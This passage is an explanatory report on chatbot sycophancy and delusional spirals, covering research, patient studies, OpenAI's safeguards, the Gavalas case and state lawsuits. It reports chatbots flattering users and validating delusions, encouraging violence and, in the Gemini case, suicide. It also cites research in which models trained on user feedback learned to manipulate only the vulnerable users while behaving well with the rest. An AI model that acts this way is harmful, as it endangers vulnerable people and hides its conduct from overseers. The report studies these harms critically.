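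P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A is flattering, B is honest, and users pick A 60 percent of the time. The formula then makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward does not record why users liked A.

Training then shifts the chatbot toward answers with higher rewards. In the standard formula, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, a β of 1 would make it give the flattering answer 60 percent of the time, matching the share of users who preferred it. A β of 5 would raise that to 88 percent, and a β of 10 to 98 percent, so the 40 percent of users who preferred honesty would almost never get it.

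Another reward signal, for accuracy, can keep training from favoring flattery. If the user signal puts the flattering answer about 0.4 ahead and the accuracy signal puts the honest answer 0.5 ahead, the honest answer scores about 0.1 higher overall when the two signals have equal weight. But if the company raises the weight of the user signal by half, the flattering answer scores about 0.1 higher. OpenAI describes the April update as a shift of this kind. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks rate single answers, not pairs, so they need a different formula, but they can have the same bias.

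Real preferences do seem to favor agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found higher rewards for agreeing with a user's false belief than for correcting it.

Averages can also hide what happens to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2 percent of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with the rest. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o did this, but an A/B test that reports average satisfaction would probably miss it.

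A company can reduce sycophancy if it tries. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 scored much lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o on a benchmark called Spiral-Bench.

### Memory and long conversations

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so once ChatGPT has written that a user's theory is sound, it will probably keep agreeing. A new chat would normally leave those replies out, but ChatGPT's memory can carry the claim over if, for example, it has stored a note that the user discovered new physics.

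OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it broadly increased sycophancy. Both could easily be true, because most people's stored facts are about recipes or work, and memory would matter most for the few who have a false story that it can carry into later chats.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured how long delusions persist in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how each delusional message changed the odds of later ones. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later replies for longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, so their effects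 accumulated. On average, this accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's accumulated influence on the user raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half.

These results suggest that sycophancy is only part of the problem. The chatbot may start a false story by agreeing with the user, and it keeps the story going by staying consistent with its earlier replies. A less flattering chatbot could still do harm if it never retracted anything it had said.

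The study also found that a model with influence in both directions fit the logs far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. This is evidence about the order of events but does not prove cause. For instance, a yes-or-no label leaves out how intense a message was. If ChatGPT's replies reflected the user's growing intensity, they would help predict the next message even if they had no effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could establish cause, and that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

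Computer simulations avoid the ethical problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational simulated user can enter a delusional spiral when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the chatbot can still choose only the facts that support the user's belief. The simulation shows that sycophancy could produce false beliefs without any prior illness, but not that this happened to Irwin or anyone else.

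### The arguments over illness

People disagree partly because they use one label for different things. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous describes four roles a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. As a co-author, it encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. As an object, it is what the delusion is about.

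Plaintiffs and victims' advocates argue that OpenAI put engagement before safety. They can point to the staff warnings, the attention managers paid to daily user counts, and the decision to release the April update despite testers' doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's safety researchers had also suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but the company didn't take up the idea until months later. Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman said in October 2025 that a model like GPT-4o could make things worse for people whose mental health was already fragile, which comes close to admitting that it could amplify delusions. The warnings and user counts are evidence of carelessness, but they don't show that any particular person fell ill because of it.

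OpenAI says that AI's causal role is unsettled and that some of these users might have become ill anyway. Even if chatbots had no effect, many users would develop psychosis by coincidence, and their delusions might involve ChatGPT, as earlier patients' delusions involved radio and television. After reading the news reports, Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. He thinks chatbots are very rarely catalysts. However, clinicians may miss cases if they don't ask about chatbots.

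Most psychiatrists quoted treat heavy chatbot use as a possible risk factor. Torous notes that people in the reported cases often stayed up all night and withdrew from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. A chatbot could therefore do harm by keeping people awake, and its flattery would matter mainly because it kept them chatting. But heavy use can also be a symptom. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told López González for *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that one of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.

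GPT-4o's defenders say the model helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt and led him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it made her more confident and warned that removing it could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions related to its retirement, according to To Vima, and some users compared the criticism to the moral panic over violent video games.

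The defenders are right that any account of GPT-4o's effects must include its benefits. The warmth that drew some people into delusions may well have kept others alive. But neither Estrella nor Irwin can know what he would have done without ChatGPT. Anyone who accepts Estrella's account of what helped him has no good reason to dismiss Irwin's account of what harmed him. The comparison with video games is also weak in one respect, because a game does not affirm players' own false beliefs.

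### Evidence from patients

Sakata's 12 hospitalized patients show that such cases reach psychiatrists, but he had no comparison group. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of a 26-year-old woman they treated at UCSF, who had no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication.

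Her chat log suggests that ChatGPT contributed to her delusions. But she also took a prescription stimulant, had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she lost sleep again and the delusions returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This suggests that she could become psychotic without a sycophantic chatbot, but a first episode makes another more likely, so she might not have had the first without one.

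For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in Denmark for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. They found 126 patients whose notes mentioned these words and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

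Clinicians had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, so the 38 cases do not show how common such cases are. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, called the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, which also stresses that the study does not establish a causal link. The records end in June 2025, too early to include much of what followed that spring's changes to ChatGPT.

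In October 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a larger study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Psychiatric News summarized it in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*. The researchers identified 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 64 percent of these cases and as the object of the delusion in 21 percent, but rarely as a catalyst.

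Yet 61 percent of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. At least seven of these first-episode patients must also have had a chatbot rated as an amplifier, so the raters evidently thought their symptoms had begun before the chatbot made them worse. That is hard to judge from medical notes because psychosis often develops gradually. The rating system also has not been clinically validated.

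The study also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks, because the months after the release make up about 57 percent of the study period. An even spread would put 16 cases there, and ChatGPT's rapidly growing audience would probably add more.

Reports from users and families differ from the Vanderbilt ratings. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project. In 45 percent, the affected person appeared to have developed a new mental illness, and in 11 percent, an existing illness reportedly got worse. But the form for relatives and friends did not ask about past diagnoses, so some illnesses that looked new may not have been.

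Clinicians coded delusions in 102 of the accounts and found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Most of the cases with dates began between April and September 2025, after the sycophantic update and the extension of memory. Morrin and colleagues note that rising chatbot use could also explain this clustering. The survey's timing may also have contributed, since it opened in August 2025 and people tend to report recent events.

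### Evidence from chat logs and a trial

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what chatbots write during delusional spirals. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, the same group whose logs Mehta and colleagues modeled. A language model checked each message for 28 features and agreed with the researchers' judgments about 78 percent of the time. It labeled more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages sycophantic. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth.

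The 70 percent figure is hard to interpret. The most common kinds of sycophancy included restating what the user had said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions, so they had no ordinary chats for comparison. They also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send such messages.

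A randomized trial could in principle separate cause from coincidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. For 28 days, participants used GPT-4o through text or one of two voice modes, on different kinds of topics. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

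However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of chat but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. They assigned nobody to go without a chatbot or to use a less sycophantic one. The average participant chatted for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28, whereas Irwin sent 1,460 messages in two days. The trial did not measure delusions, and it was far too small to detect new psychosis. At the background rate of about 27 first diagnoses per 100,000 people a year, the expected number among 981 people in four weeks is 0.02, so even a tenfold increase in risk would probably have produced no cases.

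### What would settle it

If ChatGPT merely accompanied a delusion, the symptoms would follow much the same course whatever it replied. If it amplified the delusion, symptoms that had already begun would worsen after validating replies and ease when the replies changed or the person stopped using ChatGPT. Testing this requires chat logs matched to dated medical records, and information about sleep, drug use and medication. UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' logs with their treatment histories, according to López González.

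To show that ChatGPT causes psychosis, researchers would need to compare similar people who got more and less sycophantic versions. OpenAI's past A/B tests may already contain such a comparison. In a group of a million users, about 22 would normally get a first diagnosis of psychosis in a month, and a version that doubled the risk would raise that to about 45. Researchers would then have to follow both groups for longer to learn whether the extra cases would have happened anyway. If the group with more cases later had unusually few new ones, the chatbot had probably only made those illnesses start sooner. If the gap in total cases never closed, it had probably made people ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

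## OpenAI's safeguards and parental controls, and whether they work

OpenAI has added many safeguards to ChatGPT since the Journal's first article on Jacob Irwin, and its own posts explain how most of them work. Many are for teenagers or people at risk of suicide, and fewer deal with delusions in adults, the main subject of the Journal's 2025 series.

### August 2025: break reminders, GPT-5 and a plan for delusions

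On August 4, 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders for all users. During a long session, the company uses a pop-up to ask whether this is a good time for a break, with buttons labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't specify how long a session must last to trigger one. In the same post, the company admitted that GPT-4o had at times fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

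The pop-up interrupts the session but doesn't change what ChatGPT writes. Irwin could have dismissed it with a click and continued the conversation in which ChatGPT wrote that he was "ascending".

Later that month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model and tried to retire GPT-4o, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Restoring the old model probably weakened this safeguard for the users who most needed it, because the people most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to switch back.

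That post, from August 26, also contains OpenAI's first specific plan for delusions. Its example is a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and wants to drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or take the claim as play and reinforce it. The company was preparing an update to GPT-5 that would ground such a person in reality by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest. Of the plans OpenAI announced that summer, this one comes closest to Irwin's situation.

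OpenAI also conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

Under an existing safeguard, human reviewers read a conversation if OpenAI's systems detect that the user is planning to harm someone else. The reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. Soelberg's public chats contained no discussion of killing his mother, so they might not have triggered a review even though ChatGPT's replies treated her as an enemy.

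### How the parental controls work

OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), and launched them on September 29. A parent or guardian can invite a teenager, who must be at least 13, to link their accounts, or the teenager can invite a parent. The controls take effect only once the teenager has agreed to the link, so a teenager can refuse supervision.

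Linking the accounts automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only the parent can switch this filter off. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice mode, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of training data. The memory switch and the limits on role play are the most relevant to delusional spirals, which often involve a persona or a story that carries over from one chat to the next.

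If OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. A teenager who believed he had overturned physics but never mentioned self-harm would probably not set off an alert.

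The teenager can also undo the link, which turns off the controls. OpenAI then notifies the parent.

### What prompted the controls

The controls are a poor fit for the cases in the Journal's articles, because Irwin, 30, and Soelberg, 56, were too old for linked teen accounts. The timing doesn't fit well either, since OpenAI promised on August 26 to introduce parental controls "soon", two days before the Journal published its article on Soelberg.

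The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death is a better explanation. OpenAI published its August 26 post just after the New York Times reported on the suit (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*). A week later, OpenAI committed to launching the controls within a month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke with Altman about the suit and said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the design of the controls.

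However, OpenAI says it had begun building family features earlier in 2025. If so, the suit may explain why it announced and launched the controls so quickly, but not why it began work on them.

The Journal's reporting is a more plausible influence on the changes for adults. OpenAI's admission about delusions came 15 days after Jargon's article on Irwin. But by then the company had worked with more than 90 physicians, which would have been hard to arrange in two weeks, and the Times had reported on similar cases in June. The Journal probably added to existing pressure.

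### October 2025: new handling of sensitive conversations

In September OpenAI announced that it would start moving conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The switch applied whichever model the user had chosen, so it also covered paying users who had gone back to GPT-4o, provided the system detected their distress.

On October 27, OpenAI said it had also retrained GPT-5, the default model, to recognize signs of delusion and mania and to avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality. It published a sample reply to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear, states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", suggests breathing exercises, and asks whether he would talk to a professional or a trusted friend.

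This is far better than the replies Soelberg got about his printer. But it oddly assures the man that he isn't necessarily "crazy" and is "paying very close attention". Someone who believes he has noticed a secret pattern could take that as a compliment.

### The changes of 2026

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and other patterns of use. If the system estimates that the user is a minor, or is unsure, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult wrongly placed under these limits can remove them by taking a selfie for an identity-checking company, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

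OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, including for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had liked and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people. According to the Journal article republished by To Vima, sources gave another reason, saying that officials had found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models.

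After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it available to developers, who could build it into their own software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own versions. Such software need not include ChatGPT's break reminders or its switch to a safer model.

In May OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional alert for adults. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which doesn't include the chats. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

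Delusions alone do not trigger this alert, so Irwin's mother might never have received one. The user must also choose a contact while they still trust someone, and they can remove that person later. Soelberg distrusted his mother and had broken with a childhood friend.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with stronger protections and more controls for parents. OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18, whether or not they have accepted a parent's invitation. But parents still get alerts only if the accounts are linked. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the rules for this version bar ChatGPT from using romantic language or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. ChatGPT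 would have broken these rules when it accepted Soelberg's idea that it had a soul, but OpenAI wrote them for minors.

### What the 65 percent figure measures

OpenAI's best-known evidence that its safeguards work is its estimate that the October 2025 update cut bad responses in difficult conversations about mental health by 65 percent compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5. OpenAI counted a response as bad if it did not fully comply with the company's guidelines. The figure measures ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users. OpenAI also gave no starting rate for real conversations, so a 65 percent cut could mean a fall from 20 bad responses in 100 to 7, or from 20 in 10,000 to 7.

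An automated grader scored the new model as 92 percent compliant and the August version as 27 percent on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI had picked these conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the August version would have failed much less often in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had presented that version as an improvement on GPT-4o, and it failed 73 percent of a test the company wrote later.

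The clinicians saw a smaller gain. In difficult mental health conversations, they found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's other figures suggest that the August GPT-5 already did better than GPT-4o, so a larger gain might have been expected. The tests used different conversations, so the numbers don't strictly conflict, but the clinicians may have noticed faults that the automated grader missed.

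The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if each had decided by tossing a coin. A model can follow the guidelines perfectly and still give replies that many psychiatrists would reject.

OpenAI has a good case despite these limits. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice, and ChatGPT's scores improved in both the automated tests and the human ratings. A chatbot is very likely safer if it stops agreeing when users say they are under surveillance.

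### Tests in long conversations

Delusional spirals can run for hundreds of messages, so tests of single replies may miss the worst failures. OpenAI's October post reported over 95 percent reliability in long conversations, but that result was for suicide and self-harm, including requests for instructions. Refusing a forbidden request late in a conversation is a different task from disagreeing with a theory that ChatGPT has repeatedly praised. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that it had developed new tests that simulate extended mental health conversations.

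In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families and had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk for mental health support. It found that ChatGPT had become better at detecting crises but grew less safe in extended conversations. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) explains that chatbots often replied appropriately to clear, brief prompts but missed clues and became distracted in longer chats.

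The group tested ChatGPT again between July and September 2026, before and after the launch of the teen version. Its testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and to 17-year-olds without one, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. In October, the group concluded that some protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. These results are more recent than OpenAI's 65 percent figure, but they come from testers using teen accounts and provide little evidence about delusions in adults.

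The evidence about delusions is more encouraging. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, and the UCSF patient found GPT-5 harder to manipulate, although her delusions still returned.

### How warnings failed in the Gavalas case

The Journal's reporting on Google's chatbot Gemini shows that a safeguard can activate many times without ending a delusion. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man with no documented history of mental illness, came to believe that Gemini was his wife and died by suicide in October 2025. Jargon reported the case in the Journal on March 4, 2026, and To Vima republished the article as *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*.

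The Journal later analyzed his chats, which contained more than 4,700 messages. Gemini tried to return him to reality at least 12 times and suggested crisis hotlines several times, according to NDTV (2026). Twelve attempts would be about one for every 390 messages.

The attempts often failed in the same way. Gemini said it was an AI, Gavalas became distressed and steered the conversation back to their story, and Gemini went along with him. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, Google's motion to dismiss his father's lawsuit describes an exchange in which Gemini tried to end the conversation for his safety and he replied that it had misinterpreted him. On his last day, Gemini directed him to a hotline and also encouraged him to die.

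A likely reason is that each warning was a short passage in a very long text, nearly all of it a love story in which Gemini played the wife. The person reading the warning also has a strong motive to explain it away.

Google says that Gemini clarified it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". That shows that the system detected the danger, but the number of warnings doesn't show whether they worked. The same is true of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. To judge the warnings, we would need to know whether the chatbot kept to them when the user objected.

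Gemini is a different product, so the case doesn't prove that ChatGPT would fail in the same way. But Gemini also failed when researchers simulated a delusional user called Lee. Lee asked for help writing a letter to explain their conversations, and Gemini warned that Lee's family would "respond with fear, not understanding", according to 404 Media.

### The complaint that safer models are cold

Many people who liked GPT-4o find the newer models distant, and some resent ChatGPT switching them to another model without asking. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* describes a user who mentioned that a storm had knocked over his plant and got a reply that began "Just breathe". Such false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones, and may also drive them to products with fewer safeguards.

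OpenAI accepts part of this complaint. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and cited the principle of "treating adults like adults". Most adults who write fiction or role-play with a chatbot are in no danger, and restricting all of them to protect a few has a real drawback.

But the argument from freedom is weaker for someone in a delusional spiral, who may not know that the chatbot is misleading them. Altman said in October 2025 that GPT-4o was causing some of the users who chose it "harm that they really didn't want", but he promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being.

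A model can also be warm without agreeing with the user. OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft is kind to the user and still rejects his belief. If OpenAI's models can keep doing this over hundreds of messages, they can be both warm and safe.

### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general have challenged OpenAI's public claims about safety. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products. They list encouraging paranoia and delusions among the harms, alongside suicide, violence and bad medical advice. They also note that users can easily get around some of the safeguards.

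OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. All the allegations may concern events before the teen version launched in August, which may help OpenAI's defense, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

OpenAI's response in 2025 had encouraged Bonta, but he sued the company in November 2026. His complaint opens with a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental AI agents rather than harm to ChatGPT's users, though it also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims.

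The states, unlike Irwin and the two estates, are suing largely under consumer protection laws. They may therefore be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT made any particular person ill. A win would be weak evidence about whether the newer safeguards reduce harm.

### What data would show that a safeguard works

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media asked for some simple figures that are missing: how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. The equivalent figures for break reminders are how many people stop chatting when they see one and how many come back an hour later.

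After ChatGPT first challenges a user's delusion, OpenAI could check the next 50 replies and the user's later chats to measure how often the model returns to affirming it. By that measure, most of Gemini's 12 attempts with Gavalas would count as failures.

OpenAI could test whether a new safeguard benefits users by giving it to a randomly chosen group first and comparing them with users still waiting for it. Researchers could measure all-night sessions and, for users who consent, emergency visits and hospital stays. They would need to follow people and not just their ChatGPT accounts, because if a safeguard only drove users to another chatbot, OpenAI's data would show fewer delusional conversations even if just as many people were falling ill.
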